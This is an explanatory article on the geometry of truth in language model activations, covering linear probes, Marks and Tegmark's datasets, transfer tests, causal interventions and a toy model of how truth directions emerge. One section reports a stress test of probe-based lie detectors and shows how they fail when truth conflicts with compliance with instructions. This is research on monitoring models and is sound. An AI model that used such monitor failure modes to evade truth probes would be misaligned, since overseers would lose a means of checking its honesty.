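# The geometry of truth representations in activation space

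## Background: activations, directions and probes

Research on the geometry of truth is about how true and false statements are arranged inside a language model. A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, and each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. For many sets of simple factual statements, the points for true statements and the points for false ones fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Researchers disagree about whether this separation reflects one direction that stands for truth in general, several directions, or a different direction for each subject and task.

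Much of the interest in truth representations comes from AI safety. A model that learned to imitate people or to please human raters can output falsehoods. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed reading answers from a model's activations, so that checking the model would not depend on its outputs.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

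A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. After layer $\ell$ the stream at a given token holds

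$$x_\ell = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_\ell,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector and $f_k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. An activation vector, in most truth studies, is $x_\ell$ for one token at one layer. In Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 that several of these studies use, it has 4,096 entries.

Layers read the stream through weighted sums of its entries, so later layers can easily read anything that an earlier layer wrote along a fixed direction. The stream also has no privileged axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single entry of an activation vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

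Researchers also have to choose a token. In the models at issue, information moves only forwards through the text, so the vector over "Chicago" in "The city of Chicago is in Canada." cannot reflect the word "Canada". Only vectors at the end of the sentence can reflect the whole claim. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which positions matter in LLaMA-2-13B by running that false sentence and swapping in, one at a time, activation vectors from the same sentence about Toronto. Swaps over the city's name, the statement's last word, its full stop and the very end of the prompt pushed the model's output towards "true". They then used vectors over the full stop, because vectors over the last word sometimes cluster by the word itself, with every statement ending in "China" grouped together. Using the full stop is a convention with decent support in some models. In LLaMA-2-70B,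 they saw information gather there for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations.

### A direction that separates true from false

In a two-dimensional example, two true statements about cities might have activation vectors (3, −1) and (1, 1), and two false ones (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The score of a point $x$ along a direction $\theta$ is the dot product $\theta \cdot x$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Along $\theta = (1, 0)$, the true statements score 3 and 1 and the false ones −1 and −3, so a cut-off at zero separates them. Along $\theta = (0, 1)$, both pairs score −1 and 1, so the scores carry no information about truth. The cut-off corresponds to a boundary perpendicular to $\theta$, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions.

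A linear probe consists of such a direction and a cut-off, which a fitting procedure finds from examples. The simplest procedure is the difference of means. With $\mu^+$ the average true activation and $\mu^-$ the average false one,

$$\theta_{\text{dm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

which is (4, 0) in the example. Linear discriminant analysis corrects that vector for the way activations scatter inside each class. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data after subtracting each class's own mean,

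$$\theta_{\text{lda}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

This is the direction with the largest gap between the class means relative to the scatter within the classes. Logistic regression makes no explicit use of means. It searches for the $\theta$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(\theta \cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

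where $y_i$ is +1 for true and −1 for false. The last term is a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search uses no labels. It takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and looks for a direction whose scores, once converted to probabilities, add up to about one within each pair and stay away from one half. This objective doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that on Llama-2-7B the method's accuracy on some datasets varies widely with the random starting point.

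### Why two probes can find different directions

We now add four statements to the example, two about very famous cities and two about very obscure ones. We assume that fame adds (4, 4) to an activation vector and obscurity subtracts it. Fame is unrelated to truth here, but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth axis. The table shows each statement's score under three probes. The logistic regression is fitted without a penalty term, so it converges to the boundary with the widest margin.

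| Statement | Activation | Difference of means (4, 0) | Discriminant analysis (17, −15) | Logistic regression (5, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, ordinary city | (3, −1) | 12 | 66 | 18 |
| True, ordinary city | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| True, famous city | (6, 4) | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| True, obscure city | (−2, −4) | −8 | 26 | 2 |
| False, ordinary city | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| False, ordinary city | (−3, 1) | −12 | −66 | −18 |
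| False, famous city | (2, 4) | 8 | −26 | −2 |
| False, obscure city | (−6, −4) | −24 | −42 | −18 |

The difference-of-means direction has not changed, but it now misclassifies two statements, scoring the obscure truth as false and the famous falsehood as true. The other two probes classify all eight correctly because their directions tilt away from the truth axis, by 41° and 31°, which mostly cancels the effect of fame on the score. Marks and Tegmark describe this as a weakness of logistic regression, since its direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. They also prove that when both classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis converge on the same direction. The difference of means also gives that direction if the clouds are round, but generally gives a different one if they are stretched at an angle.

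Whether this is a weakness depends on what the probe is for. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions that people want from a linear probe. The first is perpendicular to the decision boundary and sorts statements best. The second is the direction in which a false statement's activation would have to move to become a true one's. In the example, adding (4, 0) to a false statement's activation gives that of its true counterpart, but adding any multiple of (17, −15) gives a different point. The angle between the two directions can be large in real models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured 63° in Qwen3-1.7B, though for refusals against wrong answers rather than for truth.

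Regularisation moves a probe between these poles. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for ridge regression, which fits labels by least squares with the same kind of penalty. Take the directions along which the activations vary independently. The weight on each is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance of activation and label along that direction, $\sigma^2$ the activations' variance along it and $n$ the number of examples. With $\lambda = 0$, a direction in which activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a chance correlation. With $\lambda$ very large, only the covariance matters, and for two classes that leads back to the difference of means. When they probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, the unpenalised probe fitted the data best, but exchanging its component between two people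 left the model's predicted decade no closer to the target than no intervention at all. A heavily penalised probe fitted worse and roughly halved the error. Accuracy gives little warning of any of this. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a logistic-regression truth probe kept a training accuracy of 0.98 or more at every penalty strength, while the features carrying its largest weights changed.

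### Tools for comparing directions

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the most variable direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Researchers use the first two components to plot activations in two dimensions. The method does not use the truth labels, so if true and false statements separate in such a plot, truth (or something that goes with it) is among the largest sources of variation in that dataset. But truth need not be among the largest sources. In the eight-statement example, the top component lies about 7° from the fame direction and 38° from the truth axis.

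AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly inverted. The difference of means orders 13 of the example's 16 true–false pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe with a good direction but a badly placed cut-off can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy. This often happens when a probe is applied to a new kind of text.

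The cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016, so even a value of 0.2 is far larger than expected by chance. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, perhaps tens or hundreds out of thousands. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this makes plain cosine similarity unreliable, because it counts disagreement along directions in which the activations barely vary.

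Transfer is how well a probe fitted on one dataset classifies another. In the running example, flipping the sign of the second entry of every activation gives a second dataset, in which truth still lies along (1, 0) but the nuisance feature runs along (1, −1). Discriminant analysis on this dataset returns (17, 15), which has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the first probe. The first probe's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.69 on the new data. The two datasets share a single truth axis by construction, but the low cosine similarity and poor transfer could together mislead someone into concluding that they represent truth differently.

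### What separating the data proves

A boundary that splits the statements used to fit it is weak evidence of anything. Three points in a plane, provided they are not on one line, can take any true/false labels and a straight line will still divide them. In $d$ dimensions the same holds for up to $d + 1$ points in general position, meaning that they have no accidental alignments. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the full count. Of the $2^p$ ways to label $p$ points, the number that a hyperplane can separate is

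$$2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i},$$

with $N = d + 1$ when the boundary may sit anywhere. For $p \le N$ the sum covers every labelling.

Marks and Tegmark built several datasets of around 1,500 statements. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe could perfectly separate 1,500 statements even if they were labelled at random. With 8,194 statements, it could still do so for half of all possible labellings. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, but this does little to prevent overfitting, because a probe trained without a penalty can use the small variation in the other directions.

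The coin-toss probe would fail on statements it had not seen, which is why studies hold some back. Marks and Tegmark fit their probes on a random 80% of a dataset and test them on the other 20%. This detects probes that have memorised noise but not probes that rely on shortcuts, since the held-back statements share the template and quirks of the rest. In their Spanish translation statements, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe for probable text would easily pass the held-out test. The same probe would be wrong on nearly all of the negated versions ("does not mean"), where the correlation is −0.89. Transfer to a dataset where the shortcut fails is a much stronger test, and it provides most of the evidence about truth directions. Successful transfer is easier to interpret than failed transfer, given the flipped dataset above.

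### Statement truth and answer correctness

This literature uses "truth" for two different labels. Marks and Tegmark study statement truth, where the model processes a declarative sentence it is given and the label records whether that sentence is factually correct. They explicitly exclude question answering because, they say, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, study answer correctness, where the model generates its own answer to a question and a second model compares it with a reference answer. Their probe reads the activation vector at the end of the output.

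Unlike the label for a statement, the label for an answer depends on the model, because it marks whether the answer that model produced is correct. A correctness probe can therefore succeed by detecting how hard the question is. Kazei checked for this in Qwen3-1.7B by predicting correctness from features of the question alone, and the probe on the model's activations beat the best such baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. The yes-or-no prompts of Burns and colleagues are an intermediate case, with a question and a supplied answer. Results about one kind of label may not hold for the other.

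### Four claims to tell apart

The strongest claim is that a model has one truth direction. If so, a probe that does not rely on spurious correlations should work on statements of any topic and form. A second claim is that a model represents truth along several directions, which span a small subspace. A probe that uses only one direction would then fail systematically, for instance on negated sentences, but a probe that uses the whole subspace would work on them. A third claim is that the directions differ by task or topic. Probes would then work only on the kinds of statements they were trained on, and no small shared subspace would let them generalize.

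The fourth claim is that the code is nonlinear. In the simplest case, true statements sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are then zero, and no straight line separates the two classes, though a curved boundary does. The usual test is to fit a small neural network at the same layer as the linear probe and see whether it does clearly better. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) runs this test on medical questions with a network of 128 hidden units. Azaria and Mitchell's early truth classifier from 2023 was a small neural network, and later studies got similar accuracy from logistic regression. The four claims also overlap, since a model could have one direction common to all tasks and others specific to each.

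## The view that truth is one linear direction

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known test of the claim that a model has a single truth direction. The first version of their study, published in October 2023, used LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. They enlarged it in August 2024 to compare Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Much later work on truth directions, including some that disputes their conclusion, reuses their datasets.

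Truth probes had a poor record at the time. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on sentences containing "not". The probes of Burns and colleagues had similar trouble. These failures suggest the probes relied on shortcuts. In a talk on the first version, Marks also complained about the data in earlier collections. His examples of bad items included "The earth avoids the sun" and a claim that footballs are spherical, which he thought someone had labelled false with American football in mind.

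### Datasets with few clues besides truth

Each of the curated datasets has one topic and one template. One has 1,496 statements that place a city in a country, and another has 354 statements that give an English meaning for a Spanish word. Two more have 1,980 statements each and compare numbers, one with "larger than" and the other with "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark also made negated copies of the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

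Much of the effort went into removing other clues. Countries appear at the same rates in the false city statements as in the true ones, so an ending such as "China" doesn't indicate whether a statement is true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted Spanish words with several reasonable translations. In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the whole sentence is true half the time. The numbers run from fifty-one to ninety-nine because number size would dominate the principal components if small numbers were included.

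Researchers who write their own test sentences can mislead themselves, so Marks and Tegmark added three messier collections from other groups: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 claims on many subjects and 31,960 statements of factual recall. Some of these have doubtful labels, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled "true".

### Finding where the truth value sits

Marks and Tegmark used the swapping experiment with Chicago and Toronto to choose which activation vectors to study. The prompt contained two labelled statements, then the test statement, then the words "This statement is:", so that the model would continue with TRUE or FALSE. For every token and layer, they recorded how much a swap changed the log-probability of TRUE relative to that of FALSE.

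In LLaMA-2-13B, the influential vectors over the city's name probably encode which city it is. Those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since the model's output step converts them directly into words like "true". Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the cluster over the statement's last word and full stop stores the truth value of the whole statement, and they took their activations from the deepest layer of that cluster (layer 15 in the 13B model). They chose this layer based on causal evidence rather than on where a probe scored best.

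### How true and false statements separate

Marks and Tegmark dropped the labelled examples for the principal component plots, so nothing in the input prompted the model to judge truth. They also subtracted each dataset's mean. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in the curated sets separate clearly along the top two components. The separation appears quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for sentences joined with "and". In the first version of the paper, they removed the top few components from LLaMA-13B's activations and found almost no linearly accessible truth information left.

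This structure comes from the model's training. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations on statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs on held-out statements were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the same probes on the trained model.

A single truth direction requires more than separation within each dataset, because the axes of separation also have to agree. Marks and Tegmark found that they align "often, but not always". In the 13B model, the first principal component of the city statements also separates true from false in other datasets, including uncurated ones. But there are clear exceptions:

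- "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in the 13B model. In the 70B model they separate along a common direction. The 7B model groups these statements by surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty".
- City statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers of the 13B model. Further up, the two axes are perpendicular, and in later layers they align.

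### Why the axes might disagree

Marks and Tegmark consider three explanations in the first version of their paper. The model may have no truth direction, only features that correlate with truth in particular datasets, such as the association between a city and its country. It may have separate truth directions for negations, comparisons and other types of statement. Or it may have one truth direction alongside other features whose correlation with truth changes sign between datasets. They favour this last explanation and call it misalignment from correlational inconsistency.

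A small calculation shows how it would work. Suppose the model has a truth feature and, perpendicular to it, a feature for close association, which is high whenever a sentence mentions Paris and France together. Among plain city statements, the true ones score higher on both features. Among negated statements, the true ones score higher on truth and lower on association, because "Paris is not in France" is false. If the gap between true and false is $a$ along the truth feature and $b$ along the association feature, the differences of means for the two datasets are

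$$\delta_{\text{plain}} = (a, b), \qquad \delta_{\text{negated}} = (a, -b),$$

and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

When the association gap is three times the truth gap, the cosine is −0.8 and the datasets separate in nearly opposite directions. The cosine is 0 when the gaps are equal and 0.8 when the truth gap is three times the association gap. A truth feature that strengthens from layer to layer would therefore produce the sequence in the 13B model, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned. This explanation also fits the number comparisons, because a feature for "the first number is bigger" correlates positively with truth in "larger than" statements and negatively in "smaller than" statements.

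Averaging $\delta_{\text{plain}}$ and $\delta_{\text{negated}}$ gives $(a, 0)$, the truth direction alone, so a probe fitted to statements together with their opposites should transfer better. However, perpendicular axes are equally compatible with separate truth directions for plain and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the same negation results with a two-dimensional truth subspace.

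### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to the city statements, to the "larger than" statements, and to each of these sets combined with its opposite. They used logistic regression, the difference of means, and contrast-consistent search, which needs the combined sets because it works on pairs of opposite statements. They then tested every probe on all the true/false datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted only to number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, whichever method was used. This is the best single result for the one-direction view. Statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" share no subject and hardly any words with the translations, so few shortcuts could work for both.

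Adding opposites raised average accuracy, as the calculation predicts. For the city statements, most of the gain came on negated translations, so the probe may simply have learned to cope with the word "not". The number comparisons are better evidence. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" improved accuracy on other datasets, even though nearly all of these look nothing like number comparisons. (Liu and colleagues later took the idea of diverse training data much further, with a probe fitted to many datasets at once.)

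Marks and Tegmark subtract each test set's own mean, which automatically makes the cut-off about right for every dataset, so the accuracies measure only the quality of the direction. In the first version of the paper, they say that many of their training sets did not determine the best cut-off, and they leave that problem to later work. A monitor that has to judge one sentence at a time can't subtract the mean of a balanced test set.

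*How well do truth probes generalise*, an independent replication, tested probes in Llama-2-13b-chat on a wider range of material. Some of its 18 datasets ask about the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. It reports recovered accuracy, which compares a probe's accuracy on a new dataset with that of a probe fitted directly to that dataset. Of the probes from layer 13 onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference of means from layer 21, averaged 92.8%. The write-up offers two possible reasons why most probes fell below 80%. Other features may interfere with the truth direction, or the model may have several highly correlated truth directions.

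Marks reported some results from his own experiments in a comment on the replication. In the 13B model, datasets that rely on recalling facts transferred better to each other than to number comparisons. City statements joined with "or" never transferred well, and he had no explanation. Including negated statements in the training data usually made transfer to plain statements a little worse, which the simple two-feature calculation doesn't predict.

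### Truth or probable text

A truth probe might only be detecting probable text, since truth and probability are correlated in the plain city statements (0.85 in LLaMA-2-70B) and in the translations. In the negated statements, the correlation is negative (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations). For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives France a higher probability than any other country, although that ending makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the negated sets as a control for probability.

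They also trained probes to detect probable text, using 10,000 passages of ordinary text generated by LLaMA-13B. Each passage ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. These probes classified the plain translations well but scored below chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. Truth probes often did well on the same datasets, so the 13B and 70B models must encode something relevant to truth beyond how plausible the text is.

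This result has held up in a newer model. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to the city and translation statements, both plain and negated. They then wrote prompts with worked examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, making a wrong answer to the next question more probable than the right one. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.982.

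The probe failed on a different confound, compliance with instructions. In a further test, each question came with a formatting instruction, such as to answer in square brackets. The right answer broke the instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The AUROC was 0.070, so the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. Marks and Tegmark had excluded compliance with instructions from their definition of truth, and their bare statements contain no instructions. But von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models still link truth to compliance, because post-training teaches them to be honest and a dishonest answer breaks that rule.

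They then added statements about chemical symbols, and questions whose system prompt demands the wrong answer, to the training data and fitted another linear probe. The new probe scored 1.000 on both tests, but they had designed the added questions to break exactly these correlations, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The probe also scored 0.976 on answers by role-played characters such as flat-earthers, which were not in its training data. So a single direction can pass these tests in Llama 3.3 70B, but the original datasets are too narrow for a probe to find it.

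### Moving activations along the direction

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe has found. Marks and Tegmark therefore changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's answers. They gave the model two labelled translation statements and an unlabelled one, and added a vector $\theta$ to the cluster of activations over the end of the unlabelled statement. They scaled $\theta$ so that adding it would change the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one.

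Let PD be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, with $PD^+$ its average over true statements and $PD^-$ its average over false ones. If $PD^-_*$ is the average over false statements after the intervention, the normalised indirect effect is

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

The score is 0 if the intervention does nothing, and 1 if the model becomes as confident in false statements as it normally is in true ones. A matching formula covers the opposite experiment, which subtracts $\theta$ from true statements. In the first version's experiments on LLaMA-13B, the average PD was 0.55 for true statements and −0.45 for false ones. The best direction scored 0.95 on false statements, raising their average PD to about 0.50, and 1.41 on true statements, lowering theirs to about −0.86, well below that of ordinary false statements.

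The table gives the revision's results. The first number in each cell is for making false statements look true, and the second is for making true statements look false.

| Probe fitted to | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
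| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities almost completely reverses the 13B model's true-or-false judgments about Spanish vocabulary. This is strong evidence that the model uses something the two kinds of statement share. Directions found by difference of means also change the 13B model's judgments more than those found by logistic regression in every comparison, although the two methods classify translations about equally well.

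Part of that advantage comes from the scaling. For the difference of means, $\theta$ is exactly $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. For logistic regression, the scaling rule gives the projection of $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ onto the probe's direction, which is shorter unless the two directions coincide, and half as long when they are 60° apart. An appendix to the first version allows for this by trying many step lengths at one layer of LLaMA-13B and keeping the best for each probe. With probes fitted to cities and negations, the average PD for false statements then rose to nearly equal values, 0.39 with logistic regression and 0.43 with the difference of means. The gap stayed large for true statements, which reached a PD of −0.18 with logistic regression and −0.79 with the difference of means.

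The last row of the table fits poorly with the one-direction view. The difference between likely and unlikely text is a poor truth classifier, yet in the 13B model it has an effect of 0.70 on false statements. Marks and Tegmark point out that all the test statements are translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Intervening on those statements can hardly separate the effect of truth from that of probability, so the case for distinguishing the two depends on the classification results. Oddly, adding "smaller than" statements weakened the intervention in the 13B model, from 0.71 to 0.26, while making the probe more accurate on translations.

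### Larger models and more abstract features

Marks and Tegmark attribute the differences between model sizes to larger models representing more abstract features. On their account, small models represent surface features of the text, while large ones also represent general concepts such as truth. Models of intermediate size may have features like "close association" that track truth in some datasets but not others. They suggest that a similar progression may take place across the layers of a single model. Their account fits the finding that probes transfer better in larger models, and the way the number comparisons go from clusters to opposite axes to a common axis.

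Three models are a small sample, but Bao and colleagues tested eight, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They also succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, as many as in the larger but older Llama-2-13B, so parameter count alone can't explain the results.

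How well a single direction captures truth may depend more on how many facts a model can produce than on its size. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a full linear probe with a single truth axis in fourteen small models from six families. The single axis falls further behind the probe in models that can produce fewer of the facts themselves. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which tests Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, reports weaker separation in the smaller ones.

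### Simple statements and common belief

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they studied only one model family and only simple, uncontroversial statements. Later studies have gone beyond both limits, with mixed results for the one-direction view. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) find that truth directions depend heavily on the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* keeps a general direction but adds narrower ones.

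Tests on simple statements also don't establish what the direction represents. People rarely disagree about where Chicago is, so labeling statements about its location by whether they are true, widely believed or easy to verify gives the same result. Marks called this the biggest limitation of the work. He wants to use truth directions to supervise models that know more than their users, and a direction that represents consensus or the user's beliefs would be useless for that.

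Claims that people once believed offer a partial test of whether the direction tracks truth or belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted probes to Marks and Tegmark's data and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. One test statement for Darwin was that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false claims accepted in the character's era averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, and claims that were true both then and now averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the average for the false claims by only 0.05, so the direction does not simply follow the beliefs of the character the model is playing. But even before fine-tuning, these claims seem to have scored higher than ordinary falsehoods, which could happen if the direction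 partly reflected how many people have believed a claim. The test cannot separate truth from present-day consensus, because its labels follow that consensus.

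## How training could produce a linear truth direction

Language models learn to predict the next token from text that isn't labeled true or false, so it is not obvious why they would develop the kind of linear truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a transformer small enough to analyze by hand, and a truth direction forms in it during training. Their starting point is the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If this hypothesis holds, a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true.

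Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed, in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that models group sources into truthful and untruthful "personas" by shared features such as a formal style. But the toy data of Ravfogel and colleagues contain no stylistic cues, so the model can detect a falsehood only by comparing it with what it has memorised.

### Why tracking truth lowers the loss

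Each training example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, which are a subject and an attribute followed by a second subject and attribute. Each subject $x$ has one correct attribute $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are random draws from the list of attributes, as in "France Lima Japan Cairo".

Suppose $\rho = 0.8$ and there are ten capitals. A model that has memorised them all but ignores the first pair should give Tokyo a probability of $0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82$. A model that checks the first pair can do better. If the first capital is wrong, the second is a random draw. If it is right, the example is true with probability $0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$, which is below 1 because a random draw is occasionally right.

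| First pair | How often | Best probability for Tokyo | For each other capital | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | always | 0.82 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| Checked, correct | 82% | 0.978 | 0.002 | 0.22 |
| Checked, wrong | 18% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.32 |

Checking the first pair gives an overall loss of 0.78 bits, compared with 1.25 for ignoring it. As the number of attributes grows, lucky draws become rare and the saving approaches

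$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is largest, at one bit, when half the examples are true. At $\rho = 0.99$, the value used in most of the experiments, it is about 0.08 bits.

### How the circuit computes truth

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer. Each token $z$ has an input vector $e_z$ and an output vector $u_z$, each position $t$ has a vector $p_t$, and all of these are perpendicular. The starting vector $h_t$ at position $t$ is the sum of the input vector of the token there and $p_t$. Attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far, so the residual stream at that position then holds

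$$v_t = h_t + \frac{Wh_1 + Wh_2 + \dots + Wh_t}{t}.$$

Layer normalisation then divides $v_t$ by its length, and the entry along $u_z$ becomes the score for $z$ as the next token. Only the value matrix $W$, which determines what attention writes for each token, changes in training. It ends up with this structure for subjects and attributes:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

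where all four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. For France, the matrix raises the score of Paris and subtracts France's input vector. For Paris, it adds France's input vector and lowers the score of Paris. After "France Paris" these contributions cancel, completely if the coefficients are equal. After "France Lima" nothing cancels, and the stream is left with terms for France, Peru, Paris and Lima.

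At this stage a false statement has a longer vector than a true one, but no linear probe can detect this difference. Each vector is the sum of a subject part, an attribute part and a constant, so the vectors for the true statements "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" have the same sum as those for the false statements "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". Any linear score then has the same total for both pairs, so no cut-off can have both true statements above it and both false ones below. The four-point example of a nonlinear code in the background section has the same problem.

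Normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. For example, suppose all four coefficients are 3 and we ignore $W$'s output for positions. At the first attribute, the vector for a true statement is $e_y + p_2$, with a squared length of 2. The vector for a false statement has four more entries of size 1.5, because attention averages over two tokens and so halves the coefficients, and its squared length is 11. The entry along $p_2$ is 1 in both cases. After division by the length, it is 0.71 for true statements and 0.30 for false ones, so a cut-off at 0.5 separates all the true statements from the false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the trained structure has a linear separator at this token with normalisation but not without it.

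Normalisation also changes the model's confidence in what it has memorised. When the model reaches "Japan", the unnormalised score for Tokyo is 1 whether or not the first pair was true. But the vector's squared length is 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one, so dividing by the length gives normalised scores of 0.71 and 0.41. With 20 subjects, 20 attributes and the paper's scaling of the scores, Tokyo gets a probability of about 0.94 after "France Paris" and 0.35 after "France Lima". After "France Lima", Paris ties with Tokyo because nothing has cancelled the score Paris got from "France".

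There is some precedent for this in real models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B that change the model's confidence through normalisation, without changing which token it predicts.

### How gradient descent builds the circuit

In a run with 20 subjects and $\rho = 0.8$, the map from subjects to their attributes appeared in $W$ first, followed by the two subtractions and then the map from attributes back to subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues also derive all four parts, up to small errors, from three large gradient steps in a version without position vectors.

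The first step stores the facts. The later steps depend on normalisation, which fixes the vector's total length, so shrinking another part of the vector can raise the score for Paris. The second step does this by subtracting France's input vector. The third step trains the model to predict the second attribute, Tokyo. Leftovers from the first pair take up some of the fixed length, which lowers Tokyo's score. The gradient removes these leftovers by making the contributions of France and Paris cancel.

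False examples contribute almost nothing to these three steps. Even when every training example is true, the structure still forms, and the model can then separate false statements from true ones. So in this simplest version, the truth direction is a by-product of removing irrelevant context and doesn't require co-occurrence.

Co-occurrence matters once the model also learns where to attend. If all the examples are true, such a model soon attends only to the current token. This removes the leftovers more simply, and no truth signal forms. If even 0.1% of the examples are random, a truth signal does form. Ravfogel and colleagues offer a derivation for the all-true case but say that it does not explain why the signal forms when some examples are random.

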